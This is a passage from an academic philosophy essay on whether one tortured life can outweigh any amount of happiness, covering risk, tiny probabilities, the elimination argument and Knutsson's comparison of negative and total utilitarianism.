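The argument from risk also applies to the torture premise, which holds that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen sets the argument aside in his paper because that premise is itself a lexical priority and faces the same difficulty. Anyone who abandons the threshold because of risk should therefore expect to abandon the torture premise too, and to accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones.

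### Chocolate or vanilla

The first answer seems especially strange when applied to small decisions. Critics imagine someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla in an ice cream shop. If every chance of extreme suffering takes priority, and an hour of agony is enough to cross the threshold, she should first work out which flavour leads to less expected agony. She might consider choking, migraines and conditions on cocoa farms. She should consider which flavour tastes nicer only if the expected agony is exactly equal.

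A defender can reply that the calculation would take time she could spend preventing real agony, so she should follow a rule of thumb and eat what she likes. This lets her choose normally, but it makes her enjoyment matter only because ignoring it would waste time. If she knew for certain that vanilla lowered the risk by one part in a trillion, she would have to eat vanilla for the rest of her life.

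Critics also argue from a chain of small increases in risk. The chain starts with a happy future that has no victims. Each step raises the chance of one tortured life by one in a million and makes the future ten times as happy. Many people would call such a step an improvement. After a million steps, the tortured life is certain, and the future is 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> times as happy as the first. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last future is better than the first, so the added happiness has made up for the torture.

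The torture is the same at every step, and only its probability changes. So a defender of the threshold can't reply, as she could when critics compared two neighbouring pains, that a tiny physical change might make an enormous difference to how the pain feels. She has to reject some step. If she averages by pairs, she rejects every step. If she has a cutoff of 1 per cent, she can accept the early steps, but she has to explain why going from 0.9999 to 1 per cent is so much worse than going from 0.9998 to 0.9999 per cent.

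### Scaling up the gamble

Some defenders accept the first answer and say that we should pursue any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering, however small. They admit that this is uncomfortable, since people tend to round tiny chances down to zero, but they argue against rounding. Consider a gamble that creates one blissful life for certain and has a one in ten billion chance of also creating a lifetime of extreme torture. Under standard expected value theory, multiplying everything in a comparison by the same positive number doesn't change which side is better. The gamble is therefore good if and only if it would be good to create ten billion blissful lives and one lifetime of extreme torture, a version in which the victim is harder to overlook. Someone who rejects the larger package must reject the gamble too.

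The multiplication step is questionable because someone who believes in a cutoff denies that a one in ten billion chance of torture is a ten-billionth as bad as torture. She therefore won't accept that the two packages must be accepted or rejected together. The packages also differ in their possible outcomes. If ten billion people each took the gamble independently, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that nobody would be tortured.

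That difference shrinks as the number of gambles grows, though. With a hundred billion gambles, the chance of no victim is about one in 22,000. Someone buying ice cream only imagines repeating the risk that often, but a vast civilisation really would repeat its small risks that many times. The argument is therefore most persuasive for the kind of future Tännsjö hopes for.

### Ignoring the smallest chances

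Another response is to treat any probability below some level as zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and lists many philosophers who have used it to apply absolute moral rules to risky choices. Discounting also deals with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. With discounting, someone who accepts the threshold could choose her ice cream by taste, and founders could ignore a one in a trillion chance of a victim.

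Risks small enough to ignore individually can add up to a serious one. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and founders plan a million colonies, each with an independent one in two million chance of producing a tortured life. They can ignore the risk from each colony, yet there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one colony will have a victim.

The founders could apply the cutoff to their whole plan instead. Huemer considers this approach for a rule against punishing the innocent. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, a country with millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the limit, so it could have hardly any criminal justice system. We would also have to decide whose risks to count together. If we count everyone's, each new trial needs stronger evidence than the last because of other juries' convictions.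 If we count only the jurors' own, one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt while another needs to be 99 per cent sure, because the second has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent.

Founders of colonies would face the same choice. If we count everyone's risks together, a careful colony could be forbidden because strangers founded a reckless one a thousand years earlier. If we count each founder's risks separately, a million founders could each take a risk, even though no single founder would be allowed to take all those risks together.

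### Absolute priorities in decision theory

Some philosophers think expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, can handle absolute priorities better than Huemer allows. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach consider the claim that we should always save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. They ask what someone who believes this should do when the rescue might fail, and argue that she can answer her critics with this theory.

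This is possible even though that theory scores outcomes with ordinary numbers, which are Archimedean. A life can outweigh any number of headaches on such a scale if the total badness of headaches has a ceiling. Similarly, suppose that all the happiness in a future can never be worth more than a million units, and that each tortured life is worth −10 million. A future with one certain victim is then worse than Empty, however happy the rest are. With a 5 per cent chance of one victim, the expected loss is only 500,000 units, so enough happiness can make up for it. Once the chance reaches 10 per cent, no amount of happiness can make the future better than Empty.

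The two values therefore determine a cutoff, so nobody has to pick one separately. They also affect how we should judge pairs of projects. Suppose two projects each have a 6 per cent chance of a victim and nearly enough happiness to reach the ceiling. Either one alone is worth about +400,000. Both together are worth about −200,000, because the second project doubles the expected suffering and adds almost no happiness value. As in the bomb disposal case, the second project is a good idea only if the first doesn't go ahead. Like other views with a ceiling, this one gives up separability.

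Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, keeps most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but lets people with absolute commitments give up continuity or completeness. He argues that the problem of risk comes from assumptions about the structure of their theories that they needn't accept. He also warns against relying on intuition in such cases, because psychologists have found that we give small probabilities too much weight and make mistakes when we combine them. These errors should make us less confident both that a one in a trillion chance of torture is intolerable and that the ice cream example is absurd.

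Nebel calls risk the most serious problem for lexical views, and he deals with it by giving up completeness. He averages the important and trivial scores separately, and a difference between the important averages outweighs everything else only if it exceeds his minimum margin. The difference in expected agony between two ice creams is far below that margin, so the customer may choose the one she prefers. She may also go without ice cream for the rest of her life to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture, and Nebel admits that such verdicts are more permissive than seems plausible.

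In his example, we can give money to a charity that hands out lollipops or to either of two charities that each have a small chance of freeing enslaved children. On his view, we might have a duty to give to both of the charities that could free children, but no duty to give to either one alone. He compares this to promising someone that you will give each of her two children a cookie. You ought to hand over both cookies, but if you have already eaten one, you may do no further wrong by eating the other, since giving a cookie to only one child might be no better than giving a cookie to neither.

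Nebel also argues that tiny probabilities cause trouble for everyone. A demon offers to create and torture 10<sup>301</sup> people, or to flip a fair coin until it lands heads or reaches a maximum number of flips. He tortures two people if the first heads comes on the first flip, four if it comes on the second, and twice as many for each further flip. The coin leads to fewer victims than the first option unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row, so nearly everyone would choose the coin. But each possible flip adds one person to the expected number of victims, because the number of victims doubles each time while the chance of getting that far halves. If the maximum is 10<sup>301</sup> flips, a total utilitarian who maximises expected value has to choose the certain torture of 10<sup>301</sup> people.

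So the ice cream example may show that we don't know how to handle tiny probabilities, whatever we think about suffering. But the chance of a victim somewhere in a vast civilisation isn't tiny.

### Ten billion victims among 10<sup>28</sup> lives

The weaker threshold view, which takes ten billion tortured lives to condemn a future, seems better suited to risk, since one unlucky accident wouldn't be enough. But as Mogensen points out, ten billion is small beside Newberry's 10<sup>28</sup> expected future lives. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, the chance for each life must stay below

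10<sup>10</sup> ÷ 10<sup>28</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>.

That is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads sixty times in a row. Around a hundred billion people have ever lived. If each of them had faced this risk, the chance of even one tortured life among them would have been about one in ten million.

| Chance that a given life is a tortured one | Expected tortured lives among 10<sup>28</sup> |
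| --- | --- |
| One in a thousand (how common cluster headaches are) | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| One in a billion | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| One in 10<sup>15</sup> (the rate in Vast) | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| One in 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| One in 10<sup>28</sup> | 1 |

The permitted chance of extreme suffering per life also falls as the civilisation grows. If the expected population were 10<sup>30</sup>, that chance would have to be a hundred times lower, and on a threshold view the extra happiness would not relax the limit.

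A rule that limits the risk to each individual and ignores the total could permit Vast, since a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of torture is far smaller than the risks we accept whenever we cross a road. Huemer has a counterexample to rules of this kind. Joe, a soldier in a just war, can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it, which would kill a million innocent people. If no individual may face more than a 10 per cent risk, Joe has to choose the second option, because each resident's risk is exactly 10 per cent. Vast resembles that option, since every member's risk is minute but ten trillion of them will certainly suffer.

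The figure of 10<sup>28</sup> is an expected number, an average over futures of very different sizes, and this also matters. Suppose a civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance of containing 10<sup>15</sup> victims and otherwise contains none. The expected number is 10<sup>11</sup>, ten times the limit, even though there will very probably be none. Someone who goes by the average would have to call this civilisation worse than Empty, but someone who ignores chances below one in a thousand could welcome it.

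Mogensen mentions one more way to lower the chance, which is to reserve the threshold for suffering so abysmal that we can't be sure anyone will ever endure it. But being unsure is far from enough for a believer who goes by expected numbers. Suppose that engineers design minds that can barely suffer and, before anyone has built one, calculate that fewer than one life in 10<sup>20</sup> will suffer beyond the threshold. If there is a one in a million chance that they have made a mistake, and the true rate in that case is one in a billion, the overall chance for each life is about 10<sup>−15</sup>, and the expected number of victims is again ten trillion. To get that number down to ten billion, the engineers would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to one in a billion.

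## Does a threshold imply that everything should be extinguished?

If we should expect trillions of victims even when engineers design minds that can barely suffer, then someone who believes in a threshold and judges futures by their expected number of victims has to rank nearly every realistic future below Empty. Critics think this refutes her view. They argue that if the best possible outcome is for everyone to disappear, anyone with the power to bring that about ought to do so. Philosophers call this the elimination argument.

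### From Hedenius to Crisp

The earliest version of the elimination argument that Knutsson cites is by the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius. Hedenius had long held that moral philosophers should not tell people how to live, and Petersson (2009) recounts that he began to publish his own moral views only as this conviction weakened, first in the collection *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues") in 1955. He raised the elimination argument against his own view, a form of consequentialism on which some evils are too great for any goods to counterbalance. That is close to a lexical threshold view, so the objection is as old as the modern debate about such views.

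English-speaking philosophers know the argument from R. N. Smart's short 1958 note *Negative Utilitarianism*, a reply to Popper's demand for the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people are certain to suffer if humanity goes on living, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to call it the ruler's duty. Smart thought it plain that using it would be wicked.

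In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, wrote that we should be charitable and not read Popper as a negative utilitarian in this sense. The argument persisted even without this misreading of Popper, and by 2015 Arrhenius, Bykvist, Tännsjö and several others had endorsed it. Ord adds that a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the violence would cause little suffering compared with everyday life. Knutsson complains that phrases like this make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic.

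Ord also explains that most of us want humanity to continue because we think there is something good about it. Someone who counts only suffering can't give this reason, but someone who believes in a threshold can, since she thinks that happiness makes a world better and that Clean is better than Empty. So she might hope that Smart's objection doesn't apply to her view.

Crisp shows why a threshold doesn't imply that everything should be extinguished. He imagines that you could deflect a huge asteroid that is about to end any possibility of life on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that a quadrillion people (10<sup>15</sup>) may be still to come, a figure they consider conservative. Following the philosopher C. I. Lewis, Crisp puts himself in much the same position as the idealised chooser, who would live through all those lives, and says he would not eagerly accept the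 offer. Because nobody can picture so many lives, he then reduces the choice to one between an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much pleasure as you like, and immediate extinction.

Crisp thinks it "not unreasonable" to believe that nothing could counterbalance the hour. If that is correct, he says, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit. He quotes Bernard Williams, who wrote that if we grasped how much suffering there is, "surely we would annihilate the planet if we could". Crisp concludes only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should therefore give the question much more attention.

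### One victim in a very long future

Mogensen says we might think it virtually certain that at least one more person will have a life bad enough to cross the threshold. If so, it would be better if nobody ever came into existence again, however well almost everyone would have lived. He considers this the greatest drawback of accepting a threshold.

The weaker version of the view, on which it takes ten billion tortured lives to outweigh any amount of happiness, implies this result less readily. With a quadrillion people to come, Empty is better if at least one person in 100,000 has a tortured life. With a hundred billion to come, it is better only if at least one in ten does. Someone who holds the weaker version could therefore be glad that humanity survives for a few thousand more years but dread its spread through the galaxy.

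Mogensen defines both versions without reference to killing. His formula compares a population with the same population plus some extra people. Everyone alive today would live out the same life in both, so the formula favours a last generation that has no children. Smart's ruler would also cut short the lives of existing people. Suppose each of eight billion people would lose 50 units of well-being, or 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> in all. The (*S*, *H*) system counts tortured lives first and puts this loss in the second column, so it still ranks the ruler's outcome as better if the weapon prevents a single tortured life.

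A threshold for whole lives complicates the count slightly, because sudden extinction would leave some lives below the threshold that would otherwise have risen above it. For example, a girl who has spent her first ten years in torment might be about to be rescued and live seventy happy years. Her life as a whole would count as a tortured one only if the world ended today. Believers in such a threshold have to count lives like hers, though if the future would otherwise be long, extinction would probably prevent far more tortured lives than it caused.

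Ord draws further conclusions that don't apply as easily to threshold views. He argues that most forms of negative utilitarianism imply that it would be wonderful if your mother died, and that the best healthcare system is one that saves hardly anyone. Someone who believes in a threshold can reject both conclusions, because your mother's remaining years will probably contain only ordinary pains, which happiness can outweigh. They lose this defence if they let every tiny risk of agony decide the matter. They can think that nearly every individual death is a loss and still think that the end of everyone would be a gain, because a large enough group will almost certainly include someone whose suffering crosses the threshold.

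One can also favour an early end without a threshold. The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström wrote in 1978, in a passage he discusses in an interview with Knutsson, that it makes no great difference whether ten or a hundred happy generations come after us, but a substantial difference whether ten or a hundred unhappy ones do. On a strict version of this view, extra happy people add nothing, so even one slightly unhappy person would make a future worse than none.

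### Whether anyone may act on the ranking

Suppose that Empty is better than any future we could have. At least three claims could follow, depending on what else we believe. We might be permitted to let extinction happen, required to let it happen, or required to bring it about. Ord's four types of negative utilitarianism all include consequentialism, which together with this ranking implies the third claim. A person who rejects consequentialism can accept the ranking without accepting that claim. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs, even if five deaths are worse than one. Similarly, someone who believes in both a threshold and a strict rule against killing can condemn Smart's ruler as firmly as anyone else.

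Crisp's asteroid is harder for her. Letting it hit isn't killing, so a rule against killing doesn't require her to deflect it. She could appeal to a duty to rescue the eight billion people now alive. But duties to rescue usually give way when the rescue would cause something much worse. A lifeguard, for example, shouldn't save a drowning man if doing so will cause a thousand others to die. Deflecting the asteroid would, on her view, cause something much worse than letting it hit.

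Mogensen defends the threshold in two ways. First, he suggests that it could apply only to suffering so abysmal that we can't be sure anyone will ever endure it. As we have seen, this does little to help anyone who goes by expected numbers, and he grants that versions like this may be theoretical curiosities.

His second reply is that an axiology doesn't settle what we ought to do. He cites Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick, who have described reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the future would be.

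In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will each live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our own death. He thinks many of our activities would come to seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer that was decades away, and perhaps even writing a novel. If he is right, much of what we value in our own lives depends on there being people after us. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that because humanity is valuable in itself, we have reason to preserve it, as we have reason to preserve a language or a species. This does not give us reason to produce as many people as possible.

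Scheffler's reason seems weakest in the case Smart imagined, where the end comes without warning and nobody spends the last thirty years feeling that their work is futile. Scheffler can reply that the work would have been less valuable even if the workers never found out. But it is hard to believe that this loss, spread over people who never notice it, justifies letting trillions of beings live in torment.

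Frick's reason doesn't depend on what anyone notices, but it must compete with the reasons against continuing, which a believer in a threshold considers enormous. She holds that a trillion flourishing lives can't make up for one tortured life. If she then says that the survival of humanity justifies a future with ten trillion tortured lives, she needs to explain why survival can justify torture when happiness can't. She would most likely answer that she isn't weighing two goods. She might think of preserving humanity as something we owe to those who came before us, or as part of a role we occupy, as a parent owes care to a child whose life will make the world no better. That position is coherent, but many people who are certain that we should deflect the asteroid will find it odd to do so while believing that it would be better if we missed.

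Frick's reason would also require much less than most hopes for the future. A stable population of a few billion on one planet would preserve humanity as well as 10<sup>28</sup> people across the galaxy, with far fewer victims. Someone who believes in a threshold could therefore accept a duty to preserve humanity on Earth and still oppose founding colonies elsewhere. Whether the duty extends to a successor civilisation depends on what "humanity" means. Blissful robots would not preserve our species, but they might carry on the practice of reasoning and caring about things. If that practice is what the duty protects, and they did carry it on, the duty would give us less reason to worry about our own disappearance.

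### Knutsson's five cases

Knutsson doesn't deny that negative utilitarianism can make it right to kill everyone, but he argues that the theories its critics prefer can do so too. The elimination argument therefore gives no reason to choose one of those theories instead. He compares a negative utilitarian who counts only suffering with a total utilitarian.

The point about total utilitarianism is old. In 1984 Dale Jamieson described the replacement argument, according to which a utilitarian can't object to killing everyone painlessly as long as equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, replace them. Knutsson reports that academics have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite the elimination argument. He describes five cases, and the last column of the table adds the verdict, under the (*S*, *H*) system, of someone who believes in a threshold and thinks the right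 act is always the one with the best outcome.

| Case | Who would die | Theory it is meant to embarrass | Right, for a consequentialist who believes in a threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | All humans, or all sentient beings on Earth | Negative utilitarianism | Yes, if even one future life would be a tortured one |
| Paradise with Suffering | Everyone in a paradise that still has some suffering, perhaps mild and brief | Negative utilitarianism | No, if the suffering is mild |
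| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | Everyone on Earth, where future suffering would exceed future happiness | Total utilitarianism | Yes |
| Suboptimal Earth | Everyone on Earth, to make way for new beings with a greater total of well-being | Total utilitarianism | Yes, unless there would be more tortured lives as a result |
| Suboptimal Paradise | Everyone in a paradise with no suffering, to make way for beings with a greater total | Total utilitarianism | Yes, unless there would be a tortured life as a result |

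The new beings in Suboptimal Earth could be genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines, and they could live here or somewhere else. Suppose that killing the present population is the only way to bring about Clean. Eight billion people lose 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> units of well-being, and their successors gain 10<sup>14</sup>, which is 250 times as much. A total utilitarian must therefore approve of the killing. On this view, it would be right to kill us all even if the new beings' total well-being were only one unit greater than ours would otherwise have been.

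This does not require a bleak view of the world. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who believed that most beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that this is too strong even without replacement, because what counts is the sum of future well-being, which could be negative even if people alive now are happy. With replacement, the implication doesn't require anyone to be unhappy. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims have perfect lives, and the only reason to kill them is that their replacements could have slightly more well-being.

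Utilitarians have usually defended a moral theory against such examples by saying that the killing isn't as objectionable as it looks, that it would never be the best option in practice, or that a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider it. Knutsson tests each reply on both theories.

On the first, he argues that negative utilitarianism does better. We find killing least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Killing everyone to prevent future agony at least has that form, unlike killing everyone to create happier beings. More happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason for such a serious act.

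The comparison makes negative utilitarianism look better than it should. The injured animal benefits from its death, and the murderer has made himself a threat. But most of the people Smart's ruler would kill are innocent, want to live and have lives worth living. A closer comparison is killing a bystander to spare strangers from torture. Knutsson still has a point, because killing the bystander to make room for a few extra happy babies seems even worse.

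He also points out that in some scenarios the total utilitarian would kill everyone and the negative utilitarian would not. For example, if killing us were the only way to bring about Vast, with its ten trillion victims, and we would otherwise have had a smaller future with fewer victims, total utilitarianism would make killing us right. Negative utilitarianism and a threshold view would both forbid it.

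The second reply concerns practice, where Knutsson finds the considerations roughly balanced. Both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to compromise with people who hold other values. If only humans died out, wild animals, many of which suffer badly, would have more room and no one to help them. If all sentient life ended, it could evolve again, and perhaps later spread through space and cause more suffering than we would have. On the other hand, our extinction would stop us from multiplying suffering beyond Earth. Knutsson doesn't claim to have settled which theory is more likely to recommend killing in a real situation, only that critics have not shown it is negative utilitarianism.

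The third reply is that a good utilitarian develops habits and principles that would stop her from killing anyone, because people who calculate whether to murder tend to do harm. Knutsson thinks this reply fails for both theories. It doesn't rebut the claim that the killing would be right. Someone, such as a president, might also do the most good by being prepared to kill in special circumstances. And if calculating is ever appropriate, it is surely appropriate when the whole future is at stake.

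### Does the parity hold?

Knutsson's argument succeeds against critics who reject negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler but accept total utilitarianism. It is less successful in showing that the two theories are equally vulnerable to this kind of objection. On his definition, an act is right for a negative utilitarian if no available act would lead to less suffering. In a paradise with no suffering, painlessly killing everyone and leaving them alone would both lead to no suffering, so both acts are right. The negative utilitarian may therefore kill everyone in a perfect world for no reason and without replacing them, whereas the total utilitarian may do so only if the replacements would have at least as much total wellbeing.

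The theories also differ in how much must be true before killing becomes right. In Elimination, it is enough that some future suffering would occur, which is certain. In Suboptimal Earth, someone must be able to create better successors, and doing so must require killing us. If the successors could settle other planets and leave ours alone, a total utilitarian would want both populations. But if the energy that keeps eight billion people comfortable could run far more equally happy machine minds, the outcome with the greatest total would have no humans.

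The parity helps a believer in a threshold less than it helps a negative utilitarian. The table shows that if she is also a consequentialist, she faces both sets of cases except for Paradise with Suffering, which she escapes because she lets happiness make up for mild pain. But because she values happiness, she also faces Suboptimal Paradise, where she would have to require the killing, as a total utilitarian would, while a negative utilitarian would only permit it. Like the negative utilitarian, she has to approve of Elimination whenever a future victim is certain. She can still reply that a consequentialist critic is in no position to complain about killing, but she can't claim that her own theory recommends it less often.

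Adding other values to the theory doesn't solve the problem. Knutsson imagines someone who also values beauty and thinks that people should be courageous. This person would still have to approve of killing everyone, if it could be done courageously and the result was a happier and more beautiful world. A moral rule that forbids killing even when it would make things better does help, and anyone can adopt one. If the rule answers the Suboptimal Earth objection for the total utilitarian, it also answers the Elimination objection for the believer in a threshold.

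This bears on people who welcome AI successors. Tännsjö endorses Smart's objection to negative utilitarianism, yet wants humanity to step down for happier beings. Even if he hopes for a peaceful handover, peacefulness matters under total utilitarianism itself only because violence would cause distress. Anyone who welcomes successors because they would be happier than we are should be able to explain why we shouldn't be killed to bring them about sooner. If the answer is that people have a right not to be killed, the elimination argument no longer works as an objection to thresholds, because people who believe in a threshold can give the same answer.

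Succession need not involve killing. An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successor. In the article's example, genetically modified posthumans appear within a generation or two, and the remaining members of our species eventually die out, without anyone necessarily having done wrong. The total utilitarian and the believer in a threshold can still disagree about whether this outcome is good, because they can disagree about whether a few tortured posthumans would make the whole succession worse than final extinction.

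Knutsson's argument does not answer that part of the objection, as he recognises. He distinguishes the complaint that negative utilitarianism recommends killing from the complaint that it gives suffering too much weight, and his paper is mainly about the first. Someone who thinks the asteroid strike would be a catastrophe has no reason to change her mind just because total utilitarians have trouble with brains in vats.

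### Caution, cooperation and the impossibility of success

Some defenders of a threshold accept that their theory ranks extinction above a future with agony in it, but argue that this is less alarming than it sounds. They point out that nearly everyone agrees a painless end to all sentient life would be better than a world with nothing good in it where a thousand people are tortured forever. So a theory can't be refuted just by showing that it sometimes favours extinction. That is right, but total utilitarianism also favours extinction in this case, and the dispute is over worlds that also contain a great deal of happiness.

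They then give four reasons why no believer should try to bring extinction about.

The first is moral uncertainty. No one should be completely sure of a moral theory, and there may be rules against killing that the theory leaves out. How much this restrains a believer depends on how she weighs theories against each other. If she multiplies the stakes in each theory by her confidence in it, the threshold may decide what she should do even if she thinks it very unlikely to be true, because nothing else can match what it puts at stake. A 1 per cent chance that agony has priority would then be enough, just as a tiny chance of agony was. Uncertainty restrains her only if she treats a possible rule against killing as one that the stakes can't override.

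The second reason is cooperation. People with different values all do better if they compromise, and few would cooperate with someone who was waiting for a chance to end the world. This is a good reason in ordinary life, but in Smart's example no one would be left to retaliate. Knutsson describes an argument that might apply even there. It relies on a non-causal decision theory, under which we should consider what our choice reveals about the choices of others like us, as well as what it causes. In a very large universe, many agents may reason as the ruler does but have other values. If he overrides everyone else's wishes, he should expect more of them to override his. The argument applies equally to a total utilitarian who is considering replacing us, so it favors neither theory.

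The defenders think people underrate their third reason, which is that nobody could succeed in extinguishing everything. Animals would survive the death of all humans, life could begin again, and there may be suffering beings on other planets. Persuading people to stop having children would not work either, since a single community of a thousand could repopulate the Earth. They admit that this conclusion is suspiciously convenient for them. It does show that a sensible believer has no reason to be dangerous today. But in the asteroid case people would only have to stay out of the way, and the argument doesn't answer the critics' question of whether we should regret that extinguishing everything is impossible.

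The last consideration is irreversibility. When several people can each take a step that no one can undo, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose that ten people could each end the world, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that this would be for the best. There is then a 65 per cent chance that at least one will act. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The defenders conclude that no one should take such a step without wide agreement and very high confidence.

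This is good advice, but it also applies to the founders of a spacefaring civilisation. Once colonies have spread far enough, no one can call them back, and if several groups can launch them, the most optimistic group will decide whether it happens. A believer in a threshold might reasonably ask for the same wide agreement before anyone launches them.

The defenders say that we should first find the correct theory and then add safeguards, instead of rejecting every theory with disturbing implications. Their four reasons are safeguards of this kind. They make it very unlikely that a thoughtful believer would harm anyone, which answers the suspicion that she is a fanatic. But three of them do not change the ranking, or the implication that Smart's ruler would be right to use his weapon if the circumstances were perfect. The fourth, moral uncertainty, comes nearest to answering the objection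 itself, because it allows that the theory may have left out the reason why the ruler would be wrong.

### Putting autonomy into the theory

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to build that reason into his theory. He agrees with strict negative utilitarians that happiness has no moral weight, so he doesn't need a threshold. But to their one basic need, not to suffer, he adds the need to run one's own life, and he holds that frustrating either is equally bad. When reducing one person's frustration would increase another's, his theory doesn't add up the amounts but defers the case to a fuller ethical inquiry.

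Häyry therefore thinks that if all of humanity freely agreed to die out, for example by having no more children, the decision would be rational. It would not be a duty, because people have no duty to do what is merely prudent for themselves. If humanity prefers to continue, no one may push a "Big Red Button" that would make it disappear. Häyry extends some of this protection to animals, which can't vote on their survival but generally struggle to stay alive. He thinks we should be wary of overriding whatever will that struggle expresses.

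This makes killing wrong for a reason within the theory, and someone who believes in a threshold could adopt that reason. But Häyry's argument for his verdict is questionable, because he treats humanity as a single agent that accepts its own suffering by choosing to continue, and the victims of the far future have accepted nothing. When he discusses having children, he does count the frustrations those children will face, and concludes that would-be parents have a strong, though not final, duty not to reproduce. If he counted future victims the same way in the button case, he would find a conflict between the autonomy of the living and the suffering of those to come. By his own procedure, he should then defer the case instead of deciding it.

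Crisp's asteroid case leads to the same result. Humanity doesn't accept the impact and, we may suppose, only you can prevent it, so Häyry's theory gives you an initial duty to deflect the asteroid. But deflecting it will expose future people to suffering they haven't chosen, so under the theory, whether you should still deflect it depends on an inquiry whose content Häyry deliberately leaves open.

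## Can suffering count heavily against a flourishing future without a threshold?

Most of the difficulties with a threshold come from letting one victim outweigh any amount of happiness. Someone horrified by the ten trillion victims in Vast might want to avoid that implication while still counting suffering heavily. She could give suffering an enormous but finite weight, or limit how much value happiness can add. She could also say that the founders act wrongly but deny that their civilisation is worse than nothing. A total utilitarian would say that none of these changes is needed, because Vast and One Victim (a trillion flourishing lives and one tortured one) are both far better than Empty.

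### The case for conceding nothing

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a couple who can't decide whether to have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and having the child would be neither better nor worse for the couple and no worse for anyone else. Some people think the couple have a moral reason to have the child, and others think they have none. A total utilitarian thinks they do, because an extra life worth living makes the world better. She thinks this is equally true of the next child, or of one born on another planet in a million years.

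Beard and Kaczmarek report in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that Parfit later adopted the Simple View, on which the goodness of lives worth living never diminishes and has no upper limit. If a tortured life is also only finitely many times as bad as a flourishing life is good, enough flourishing lives will make up for any number of tortured ones.

The total utilitarian can also argue from our attitude to risk. Suppose you could either never exist or live the life of a random member of Vast. Your chance of being a victim would be one in 10<sup>15</sup>. In a rich country, the average person runs that much risk of dying on the road about every third of a millisecond. Even if torture is a million times worse than such a death, the gamble is no worse than the risk of dying on the road during six minutes of ordinary life there. Few people who are glad to be alive would refuse it. The total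 utilitarian asks how, if each member of Vast would be wise to accept, a world in which they all do so can be worse than nothing.

Believers in a threshold will point to the idealised chooser, who lives everyone's life and so endures the torture ten trillion times. The ratio of happiness to suffering is the same in both thought experiments, yet many people who would accept the gamble would refuse to live all the lives. Total utilitarians attribute the refusal to our inability to imagine so much happiness, while their opponents say people accept the gamble because they round tiny chances down to zero. Also, nobody in Vast gets to choose. Still, a person who condemns Vast may be condemning a risk she would gladly take for herself.

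Everyday choices give less support than they seem to for the view that happiness can offset suffering. Ord points out that people go to the gym, work hard to buy nicer food and sprint for the bus to get to the theatre on time. Knutsson replies that a healthy person may not be suffering at all when she exercises. If she is, she may still be avoiding worse suffering, since exercise prevents illness and missing the play would disappoint her. Someone who cared only about minimising her own suffering might do the same things. The reply is less convincing for people who accept serious pain for something they love, such as mountaineers who return to climbing after frostbite. But few of these trades involve anything like torture, and the person who suffers is also the person who benefits.

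Total utilitarians can also say that every theory of population has ugly consequences, so the ugly consequences of their own theory shouldn't count heavily against it. They can cite Gustaf Arrhenius's proofs that no theory can satisfy certain lists of plausible conditions. Knutsson (2024) notes that most of these proofs assume that making happy people happier can make up for someone else's negative welfare, so those proofs don't apply to anyone who rejects that assumption. Knutsson rejects it and thinks that an empty population is the best possible one. In his view, people disagree about population ethics mainly because they start from different judgements, and the proofs can't settle which judgements are right.

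### A very large finite weight

Suppose a tortured life is *r* times as bad as a flourishing life is good. Each future ranks below Empty if *r* exceeds its number of flourishing lives per victim, which is 10<sup>12</sup> for One Victim and 10<sup>15</sup> for Vast. With my illustrative weights, *r* is 100, so both futures rank above Empty.

If *r* is 10<sup>13</sup>, we must therefore condemn One Victim but not Vast. Someone horrified by the number of victims in Vast will think this is backwards.

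It is hard to say how large *r* is. The Americans whom Caviola and colleagues surveyed wanted, on average, about three people enjoying something like falling in love for each person suffering something like torture, which puts *r* near 3. Reports of rapture give more extreme figures. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss of his epileptic seizures "one could give up ten years of life". Ten years is about sixty million times as long as five seconds. If a tortured life were sixty million times as bad as an ordinary life is good, *r* would still be more than ten million times too small to make Vast worse than Empty.

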